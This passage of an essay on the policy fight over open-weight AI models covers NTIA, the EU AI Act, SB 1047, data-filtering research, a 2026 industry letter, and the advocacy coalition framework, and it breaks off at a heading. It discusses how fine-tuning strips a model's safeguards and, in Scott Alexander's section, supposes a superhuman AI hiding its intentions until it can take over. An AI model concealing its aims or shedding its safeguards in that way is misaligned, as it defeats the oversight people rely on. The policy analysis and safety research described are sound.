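Other research suggests that the government would have about a year at most to act. Biden's order allowed nearly nine months for the consultation and report alone, and a new restriction would have needed more time for drafting and probably for lawsuits. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It also acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model, which MIRI had given as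 a reason to require tests first.

Advocates of openness welcomed the outcome. Prem Trivedi praised the report's broad approach in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), published by New America's Open Technology Institute. NTIA (2024) contributed to this interpretation by announcing in its press release that it "supports open models", although its officials had written that they could not tell whether the marginal risks of open models exceeded the benefits.

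The two sides had not seriously disagreed about the models of 2024, and NTIA postponed the decision about stronger ones, so nobody had to change position for the inquiry to end this way.

The government never carried out the plan as NTIA designed it. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that President Donald Trump scrapped Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct. A week before Trump took office, the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. Trump's officials withdrew those controls in May 2025, and in July his AI Action Plan encouraged companies to develop open models.

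Trump's approach to safety changed in 2026 after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model alarmed security officials with its ability to find software flaws. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, he ordered a classified process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access 30 days before a release. For a model with published weights, those 30 days would be the last chance to discover a danger while the developer could still withhold the weights.

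### The European campaign for an exemption

European negotiators reached a binding agreement while NTIA was still preparing its questions. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few politicians were thinking about large language models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt most free and open-source AI components, but it wanted developers of foundation models to assess risks, document their work and register their models even if they published them under an open licence.

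The following month, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION, Creative Commons and the think tank Open Future responded with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked lawmakers to make clear that volunteers would not fall under the Act merely by contributing to a public repository. They also asked for a usable research exemption and "proportional" requirements for foundation models that took account of open development. In *CC Joins Civil Society Letter Urging U.S. to Support Openness and Transparency*, Creative Commons later described its work on the American letter as a continuation of this campaign.

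They asked for lighter duties and did not claim that every published foundation model should be exempt from regulation. This was consistent with LAION's letter to the Parliament that spring.

The strongest opposition to binding rules came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that companies regulate their foundation models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied for light rules. The Future of Life Institute campaigned to keep binding rules for foundation models, and Max Tegmark and Cédric O argued over the issue on X.

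### What the European Union decided

Negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It divides developers of general-purpose models into two groups.

Developers of ordinary general-purpose models have four main duties under Article 53: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are excused from the first two if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The logic is that people can examine a published model themselves. Open developers still have to publish the summary because the weights do not show what is in the training data.

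That division is sensible and serves some of the openness side's aims, since published weights had often come without any account of the training data.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The preamble lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and models that copy themselves among the risks to consider.

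Eleven days after the EU published the Act, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The higher tier would therefore affect real open models. Meta's licence also still restricted companies with very large numbers of users. In July 2025, the Commission said in guidelines that a licence with such a restriction does not qualify as free and open-source, so Meta could not have claimed the exemption even for a smaller model.

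The open developers got lighter duties for most models, and the catastrophic-risk groups got safety duties for the most capable ones. The EU did not require a licence to train or release a model, and it did not ban publishing weights. France, which had come closest to opposing any binding rules on foundation models, accepted them in the final vote.

The Act leaves unclear what the duty to reduce risk requires of someone who publishes a very capable model and can no longer control the copies. The drafters wrote in the preamble that early notice to the authorities is especially important for a planned open release, because compliance measures may be harder to apply afterwards. They did not say when keeping the weights private would be the only adequate measure.

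A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, added some detail to the Act's rules. Companies that sign it promise to protect a high-risk model's weights until they publish or delete them, so the code allows publication. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could fine developers from August 2026.

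### How SB 1047 worked

California's bill caused a more bitter fight. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns against concentrated economic power. The bill reflected both groups' concerns by imposing safety duties on the developers of the largest models and planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups. LAION had wanted public computing power on a far larger scale in 2023.

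The bill dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from biological weapons or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. A developer would have to write a safety plan before training, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause or materially assist a critical harm, and could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. The state attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules.

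Under Wiener's proposal, developers would judge the risk themselves without needing a licence, and the state would step in mainly when something had gone wrong or was about to. Developers releasing open weights would still find these duties much harder to meet than the European ones, because they would also have to consider "derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions of the model.

In May, the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* criticized an early version of the bill, which covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations, or with similar performance, and required developers to be able to shut down every derivative. Developers cannot do that once they have published the weights. The bill exempted models without hazardous abilities, but a developer had to establish before training that the model would qualify, and an ability counted as hazardous even if it emerged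 only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The Alliance thought hardly any model could qualify.

The Alliance was right about the shutdown rule, which no publisher of weights could have obeyed. The rule about fine-tuning is harder to dismiss, because fine-tuning is one of the main ways an attacker would make a published model dangerous, and a safety test that ignored it would miss much of the risk. But a developer cannot test every change a stranger might make.

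The Alliance preferred regulating high-risk applications. If the legislature insisted on regulating development, the Alliance wanted a workable exemption, duties limited to what the developer controlled, and exceptions for open-source models with adequate safeguards. It conceded that nobody had yet published a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. It was concerned about future models, and accused the bill's supporters of trying to freeze open-source AI "at the 2024 level".

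### The August letter and the amendments

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August and said the bill needed changes to its "fundamental structure". Unlike the Alliance, they did not formally oppose it. They praised CalCompute, said they supported effective regulation, and offered to keep working on the text.

They repeated Jeremy Howard's argument about the maker of a pen, replacing the pen with a word processor. The comparison shows why developers should not be held responsible for every misuse, but Wiener's bill covered only enormous harms. If a model gave a novice substantial help in starting a pandemic, the comparison would no longer hold.

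Wiener had already amended the bill in June, and the legislature changed it again in the second half of August. The table compares some of the main objections with the final text.

| Objection | Change in the final bill | What remained in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot shut down copies that other people hold | The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control | Nothing of substance |
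| The exemption for safe models was unworkable | Legislators removed it, and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train | Larger open models still had to pass a risk assessment |
| "Reasonable assurance" of safety was vague | "Reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law | How a court would apply it to published weights |
| Developers would answer for other people's fine-tuning | Anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantial fine-tuning became responsible for the result | The original developer still had duties concerning cheaper changes |
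| A new state division could change which models the bill covered | Legislators abolished the division and created a Board of Frontier Models | State officials could still change the computing threshold from 2027 |

IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, from an association of privacy professionals, cited a TechCrunch report that many of the August changes to the bill followed suggestions from Anthropic. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill probably presented "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". A critic might have objected that "companies like ours" meant companies that, like Anthropic, did not publish their weights. But OpenAI and Google, two of the largest laboratories that kept their best models closed, opposed the bill, as did Meta. The opposition from OpenAI and Google is evidence against the view that the bill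 was a scheme to protect closed laboratories from competition.

Another clause in the final text favoured the openness side by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources without the model. This was a version of the marginal-risk test that open-science advocates had asked the Commerce Department to adopt five months earlier. The clause's version was incomplete because it compared the model only with public information, not with closed models.

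### Who changed position in California

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate gave it final approval the next day. Newsom had until 30 September to veto it, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), a law firm's summary.

In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but asked Newsom to consider the harm to open source and "pursue alternatives". Mozilla did not use the word "veto", but pursuing alternatives would almost certainly have required one. It criticised only one provision specifically, objecting that the law would not require officials to raise the computing threshold as AI proved safe, and it expected start-ups and academics to suffer.

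On its own, this objection looks easy to settle. Wiener could have added a duty to review the threshold, and the final bill already partly addressed the concern. Even after 2027, a newly trained model would have to cost more than $100 million to fall under the bill, so cheaper computing alone would not bring a university under it. Mozilla's argument about people who use open models was stronger, because a large company worried about its legal duties might stop publishing such models.

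In a later statement, the AI Alliance said that its concerns from May remained and supported a veto, but did not discuss the amendments. It had asked that developers have duties only where they have control, and the legislature had granted this for shutdowns but not for the assessment of risk before release. Andrew Ng, in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, called the bill an attack on open source. Like the Alliance, he objected to regulating the technology instead of its uses, so changes to the thresholds could not have changed his mind.

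Mozilla (2024) introduced the August letter by writing that the harms the bill addressed were "as of now theoretical". Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig disagreed with Mozilla about how much that mattered. In their own August letter to California's leaders, they called the bill "the bare minimum" for effective regulation. They stressed that it was light, since it required no licence or government permission before training or release and imposed no automatic liability after a catastrophe.

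In July 2023 Bengio asked the Senate to restrict powerful models to licensed organisations. A year later he backed the bill, under which companies would assess their own models and anyone could download a large one if its developer had taken reasonable care. He may still have preferred licences, but he was willing to accept much weaker rules.

Lessig's support is striking because he co-founded Creative Commons, whose licences let people share their work freely. In July 2024 he had argued in *The Economist* that not all AI models should be freely available, while Creative Commons had spent the previous year defending open source in Brussels. The two positions are compatible. Lessig accepted limits on the most powerful models without giving up the general principle of openness, and Creative Commons had asked for proportionate rules.

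After the amendments, the main dispute was over cheap modifications. A developer might spend $200 million on a model that refuses to help with biological weapons, and a stranger might then remove those refusals for $1,000. Under the bill, the developer could publish the model if tests showed the modified version was no more dangerous than public information. If it was much more dangerous, reasonable care would probably mean withholding the weights. The bill's supporters wanted this result, but the Alliance could not accept it without giving up its demand that developers answer only for what they control. An amendment that satisfied the Alliance would have removed the protection Bengio and Hinton cared about most.

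The practical effect depended on how many future models would fail the test. Someone who expected almost none to fail had little to fear from the bill except paperwork and uncertainty about how judges would interpret it.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, for different reasons from Mozilla's. He wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

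The open developers had won, but a law based on Newsom's main objection could have covered many more of them, because volunteers and universities are much more likely to publish small models than ones costing $100 million. His second objection was closer to what the Alliance and Ng had wanted.

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on a replacement. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047 partly because of its effect on open source. The group published its final report in June 2025, recommending more transparency from developers, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before it passed and Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

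SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risk, report on each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also revives the plan for CalCompute.

Wiener left the provisions that had most troubled open developers out of SB 53. The bill has no shutdown requirement and no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Companies must explain how they protect their weights from theft. The rule covers only "unreleased" weights, so it doesn't prevent companies from releasing them. A company can decide for itself whether to publish a very powerful model, but it must disclose how it assessed the danger.

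## 2025 and 2026: joint safety research and the July 2026 letter

In the fight over SB 1047, the two sides could not agree about cheap modifications to published models, a conflict that better engineering could ease. If nobody could cheaply restore a published model's dangerous abilities, catastrophic-risk groups would lose one of their main reasons for keeping weights private. People from both sides worked on this problem after 2024, sometimes together. In the summer of 2026, when Chinese open models came close to the best American ones, companies and officials went back to arguing about whether to restrict open weights at all.

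### The second Columbia Convening

On 19 November 2024, seven weeks after Governor Newsom's veto, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 people to San Francisco to discuss the safety of open AI. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) published the results in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. Its 20 authors included staff of Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Meta, Mistral and the AI Now Institute, and one person from Google DeepMind. As with the first meeting, none listed an affiliation with a catastrophic-risk group.

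The participants thought that the debate about openness focused too much on people who intend harm. They wrote that many of the most pressing problems come from well-meaning developers who deploy unsuitable systems. One of their examples was speech-to-text software in hospitals, which had inserted racial remarks and imaginary treatments into patients' records.

They therefore focused on accidental harm and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill. Their list covered child safety, harmful content (including content about weapons), discrimination, privacy, and simple ways to bypass a model's safeguards, but not loss of human control. They set aside attacks by skilled and determined adversaries, and most changes to a model's original training.

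They found gaps within those limits. Software that detects images of child sexual abuse mostly compares each image with a database of known ones, so it misses newly generated images. Developers had no open test of whether a model was safe in this respect, and laws against possessing such material make it hard to share the data needed to build one. These gaps matter especially for open models because Sayash Kapoor's group had already found that open image generators pose a considerable marginal risk. Columbia and Mozilla later launched ROOST, a project that builds and distributes free safety tools.

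Such tools do little against people who download a model to misuse it, so the meeting did little to meet MIRI's request for evidence of safety before release. The participants' catalogue did include one method aimed at deliberate tampering, a training technique called TAR that was supposed to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. Outside researchers tested it and found that it struggled to do so and damaged the model's fluency.

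### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Safeguards of this kind are weak because developers usually add them at the end of training. By then the model has already learned the dangerous material from its training text, and the safeguard training mostly teaches it not to use that material. Fine-tuning on a few hundred batches of examples can undo the safeguard training.

EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tried removing the material before training. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and had signed Mozilla's statement in 2023, had the original idea. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Deep Ignorance*.

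They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They first searched every document for terms common in research related to biological threats. More than 91 per cent of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. In the stricter version of the experiment, the team deleted all the flagged documents. In a milder version, for the last phase of training, a second program checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

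The team then needed to measure what the models had failed to learn without asking them for anything dangerous, so it used a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent by guessing at random. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version that never shows the model the options side by side.

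On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The main result was that the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, more than ten times as many steps as earlier methods had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either. The same procedure quickly undid the best of the older safeguards, so a hospital or a school could remove one by accident.

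O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged several limits. Their models were small and well behind the best open ones of the same size, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how a model would affect real laboratory work. Ten thousand steps is also not much in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two chips and anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands. They thought an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data, because the test and its accompanying collection of papers had cost over $200,000 to make.

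A filtered model can still use information missing from its training data if someone supplies it. The researchers' models answered well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. An older technique, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. That is less reassuring if the person is a novice and the model explains the paper well.

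Filtered models are also less useful to legitimate users such as virologists, because they contain less information about virology. A company with a closed model could reserve the sensitive material for customers it trusts, which a publisher of open weights cannot do. The team published its code and models but withheld a dataset of filtered training text as a precaution.

The experiment was still good news for open-science advocates, because it suggested that a developer might satisfy a test like SB 1047's and publish anyway. It also offered catastrophic-risk groups a protection that does not depend on a company guarding its servers. But the method only helps with dangers that depend on knowledge that can be separated from the rest of what a model learns. Filtering out toxic language has not reliably produced better-behaved models, and nobody has shown that a model can learn to repair software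 without learning to break into it.

### Who wrote *Open Technical Problems*

Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien, two of the researchers behind the filtering experiment, also led the much broader collaboration that produced *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The paper first appeared on 30 September 2025, and a journal published it the following March. Its 22 authors included several people who had been on opposite sides of the 2023 dispute.

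| Earlier position or employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| Had argued for withholding some models, or worked for a group that had | Yoshua Bengio (Mila); Dan Hendrycks and Steven Basart (Center for AI Safety); Elizabeth Seger (Demos) |
| Had defended open weights, or worked for a group that had | Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman (Stanford); Shayne Longpre (MIT); Avijit Ghosh (Hugging Face) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Geoffrey Irving, Yarin Gal, Robert Kirk and Andrew Strait |
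| Other researchers | Among them Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Zico Kolter (Carnegie Mellon) and Peter Henderson (Princeton) |

Seger had led the main academic case for caution, and Bommasani had helped write the reply about marginal risk. Klyman had taken part in the second Columbia meeting. Nobody from Mozilla or Meta was an author. O'Brien, who had worked on the filtering experiment for EleutherAI, now listed a research fellowship as an affiliation instead. The collaboration included people from both sides, but more academics than campaigners or company employees.

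Earlier in 2025, Hendrycks had also joined staff of Hugging Face and EleutherAI in writing *Beyond Release*, by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025). They argued that what users can do with a model depends less on the release of its components than people suppose, because it also depends on money, equipment and technical skill.

Hendrycks, Bengio and Hugging Face's Ghosh co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which states that open weights enable wider research and the "decentralization of power", but also that people can modify such models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. In 2023, the two sides of the debate had mostly used these claims against each other.

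The authors list 16 unsolved problems, from filtering data to tracing which model a modified copy came from. Several concern testing. To learn how dangerous a published model could become, its developer has to fine-tune it as an attacker would. According to the authors, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported doing this before release. OpenAI's tests also showed that the form of data filtering tried on gpt-oss was ineffective.

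Another group of problems concerns gradual release, in which a developer watches for trouble before publishing the whole model. The developer might keep part of the model on its own servers while users run the rest, or tie the model to particular chips. These ideas are far from practical use. Attackers can often reconstruct a small hidden part of a model, and methods for running a model in encrypted form work only for models with tens of millions of weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions.

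The authors could agree partly because they left out the hardest policy questions. They covered only technical safeguards, not governance or the promotion of beneficial open models. They also acknowledged that nobody yet knows whether safeguards can be made strong enough to hinder misuse, since an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. If safeguards cannot be made that strong, someone still has to decide whether to publish a dangerous model, and Bengio and Ghosh could sign the same list of research problems without agreeing on that decision.

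### Kimi K3 and the letter of 24 July

In July 2026 the Chinese open model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Stanford researchers had used this method to train Alpaca in 2023.

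A group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded on 24 July with an open letter, Fortune (2026) reported. The first copy, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), carries the names of 25 organisations, among them Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The total grew quickly:

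- 77 by 27 July, in a count by the marketing-news site PPC Land;
- 235 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026);
- more than 270 by 3 August, on Microsoft's own page for the letter.

The signatories make an argument about power that was already familiar in 2023. They write that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and that one supplier cannot lock in customers who hold the weights. They add that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

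The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", which Mozilla's 2023 statement did not mention, because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that to find and repair weaknesses, defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This argument is reasonable for hacking, where a defender can fix a flaw as soon as someone finds it. It does not show that defenders need the weights, since a company could give them access to a closed model instead. The signatories do not discuss biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

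Their requests to the government are fairly modest. They want more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in datasets and tests, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They ask officials to deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws and to leave ordinary distillation alone. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They do not say when a restriction would stop being premature, and MIRI had warned against waiting for a demonstrated harm.

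Mozilla's 2023 statement had attracted journalists, civil-rights advocates and critics of large technology companies. The July 2026 letter had much broader support, but its signatories were organisations, nearly all of them businesses or investors. EleutherAI signed, but Microsoft's list of signatories does not include the AI Now Institute, LAION or the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

Three of the four companies that had founded the Frontier Model Forum signed the letter. This counts against Yann LeCun's earlier suspicion that the closed laboratories wanted the government to shut out open competitors, although signing required little of them, since the letter does not oblige Google or OpenAI to publish a model. Four days later, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had taken over the discussion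 and kept it shallow.

### Why Mozilla signed

Mozilla's record is enough to explain why it signed the letter. It had argued since 2023 that control by a few companies is dangerous in itself, and much the same argument appears in the letter's passages on competition and dependence on one supplier. In November 2025 it had organised *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty*, a letter that urged European leaders to adopt a five-point plan for a technological future the continent could "truly call its own". A campaign against American restrictions on open models suited that aim, since European companies build on those models too.

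That earlier letter had a different set of supporters. AlgorithmWatch and the Open Markets Institute, which campaign against the power of technology companies, signed it alongside Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mistral. Demos, the think tank that employed Seger, also signed it.

The letter Mozilla signed in July 2026 left out the binding rules for developers and the competition enforcement that Mozilla had asked for in 2023. The other signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon. Mozilla may have decided that stopping a ban was the priority. By signing, it also risked lending its name to companies that use openness as a facade, a practice its president, Mark Surman, had warned about.

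Some defenders of open science thought the letter asked for too little openness. James Landay of Stanford argued in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that science and society need fully open-source models, and that Washington and Silicon Valley were discussing the right issue but framing it wrongly.

### Why Anthropic did not

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The article added that all three closed laboratories still depended on the business model Anthropic was left defending. Some people accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its sales. Dario Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

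He gave two reasons why banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. It could do that with a model it never published. He also feared that criminals would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thought open models were potentially more dangerous here because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But such criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would not stop them.

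Amodei also proposed that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He wrote that whether open models are more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He thought the tests would have to be worldwide to work, and that China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too.

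He said he agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control and its support for targeted rules on distillation. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He expected wide access to favour attackers in biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, whereas vaccinating a population takes years even when everything goes well.

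This disagreement is about facts and resembles the one between Seger's and Kapoor's groups. Amodei has the stronger case on biology, where the letter offers no argument. Its signatories have a stronger case on software, and neither side gave measurements.

His denial is consistent with his 2023 Senate testimony, which did not propose forbidding open models. His three measures would still affect open models more than his denial suggests. Two of them are meant to slow Chinese laboratories, which were publishing the strongest open models. A crackdown on distillation would also protect Anthropic's models from imitation. He did not say what should happen if an open model fails its tests, a question that the Bletchley participants and NTIA officials had also left unsettled. A laboratory whose closed model fails can add monitoring and try again, but a laboratory planning to publish its weights may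 have no remedy except to withhold them.

### A mostly neutral safety movement

In August Scott Alexander asked who was leading the campaign against open weights and found nobody who admitted to it. Some supporters of the letter suspected people who worry about extinction from AI. Alexander, who is one of them, wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" and that he knew of none for which the issue was central. A few wanted policies that would make open weights impossible, but they regarded this as a side effect.

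He acknowledged that his knowledge was incomplete. His description fits the Future of Life Institute, whose proposed pause would stop both open and closed developers. It fits less well with the campaigners who had protested outside Meta three years earlier, or with the Center for AI Safety's support for SB 1047, a bill that most burdened publishers of large open models.

Alexander said he was neutral too, mostly for reasons of politics and timing. He thought the best closed models would stay about six months ahead of the open ones, so if companies learned to control their own systems, they would have time to warn everyone else and prepare. He worried more about misuse by people. But he believed governments hardly ever act before a disaster and nearly always overreact after one, so safety advocates should save their influence for dangers that give no warning. A superhuman AI planning a takeover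 would hide its intentions until it was ready, while criminals using an open model to hack companies would be noticed at once, and the public would demand restrictions after some billions of dollars in damage.

He applied the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the typical attack has killed nobody. AI would probably make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and a small attack at that earlier stage would provoke a ban. He admitted the argument's main weakness, which is that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that the small attack might never come.

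He did not address another weakness, which is that a ban after a disaster might stop stronger models from appearing but would leave the last release available to every later attacker.

His view of concentrated power had changed more than his view of the risk. In 2015 he had thought a monopoly was hardly comparable to the destruction of humanity. Now he wrote that open weights might decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs" in a world that runs on AI. He still expected openness to be unsustainable in the long run, but thought its defenders deserved the chance to try.

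### A Chinese laboratory delays its weights

Alexander reported that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

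The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, had judged that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out. It was about as capable as a closed Anthropic model from February 2026, though well behind the strongest American models. Z.ai had published no hacking test results of its own for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3 it published scores and gave selected partners access before anyone else. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told the journalists Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

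Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. These safeguards work mainly while the model runs on the company's servers. The delay, a simple form of gradual release, had a more lasting benefit because it gave partners with early access time to look for and repair flaws in their own software before everyone had the same tool.

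OpenAI and Anthropic went further with their own most capable hacking models, requiring organisations to register, with no end date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which draws this comparison, concluded that the release made both sides of the debate more credible, because a publisher of open weights had agreed that some abilities call for caution and then published the weights anyway.

Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. It had chosen the partners, set the length of the delay and decided when to end it. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not have prevented the early release, and compulsory tests would have needed Beijing's consent.

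## Core values or negotiable positions?

By August 2026, people on both sides had changed many of their demands. Yoshua Bengio had accepted a law that did not require licences, and companies defending open weights had conceded that release carries real risks. But the two sides still disagreed about whether anyone should be able to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model. The advocacy coalition framework helps explain why people in long political conflicts compromise on some points but not others.

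### Three levels of belief

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published the framework in 1988. They wanted to explain conflicts in which people disagree about both goals and technical facts, and they took their early examples from American energy and environmental policy. Sabatier and Christopher Weible restated it in *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007), after researchers had used it in more than 80 case studies on subjects including taxation, sport and domestic violence.

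The framework deals with people who regularly try to influence policy on one subject, including researchers and journalists as well as politicians and lobbyists. It sorts their beliefs into three levels:

- **Deep core beliefs** apply to nearly every political subject. They include assumptions about human nature, the relative importance of liberty and equality, and who should take part in government. People mostly acquire them in childhood and rarely change them.
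- **Policy core beliefs** apply to the whole of one subject. They include whose welfare matters most, how much authority governments should have compared with markets, how serious the problem is and what causes it. These are also very hard to change.
- **Secondary beliefs**, or secondary aspects, concern details such as budgets, the wording of a rule or the seriousness of a problem in one place. People change these more easily because doing so takes less evidence and fewer people have to agree.

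People around Lake Tahoe, for example, were divided over whether to develop land or preserve it, a policy core question. They might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

A belief about facts can be almost as hard to change as a moral one. If the two sides differ mainly over how dangerous open models are, their disagreement is factual, but it concerns the whole subject and so belongs in the policy core. Sabatier and Weible expected it to be easier to change people's views about the causes of air pollution in Los Angeles than in the entire United States. Similarly, an experiment might persuade people that Llama 2 gives novices little help with biology without changing their view of open release in general.

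### Allies and enemies

An advocacy coalition consists of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions to some degree. They may follow a common plan or just adjust to what their allies do. They need not agree about everything. In California, commercial and recreational fishers formed a coalition against marine protected areas although they disagreed about what was causing the problem.

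Sabatier and Weible gave three reasons why such alliances last. Shared beliefs and trust make cooperation easier, loose coordination takes little effort, and members exaggerate how much they would lose if the other side won. The exaggeration comes from what they call the "devil shift", the tendency to see opponents as less trustworthy, more malicious and more powerful than they probably are. People remember defeats better than victories and screen out information that contradicts their beliefs, so their fear of the other side grows and pushes them closer to their allies. Sabatier and Weible admitted that nobody had yet tested these reasons.

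Identifying a devil shift requires comparing what people believed about their opponents with what those opponents did. Yann LeCun accused the closed laboratories of lobbying for rules that would shut out open competitors. OpenAI and Google then opposed SB 1047, and in 2026 they signed a letter defending open weights. Some supporters of that letter suspected that people worried about extinction were behind a campaign against open models, but Scott Alexander looked for the campaign's leaders and found none.

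Members of the risk side also overestimated the role of money. Max Tegmark spoke of "snark and corporate lobbying" on the other side, but few of the Mozilla statement's most prominent signatories worked for companies that profit from open models. These cases are consistent with the devil shift but don't prove it, because some of the suspicion was justified. Mistral, for instance, lobbied for light rules in Brussels.

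### What a split at each level would look like

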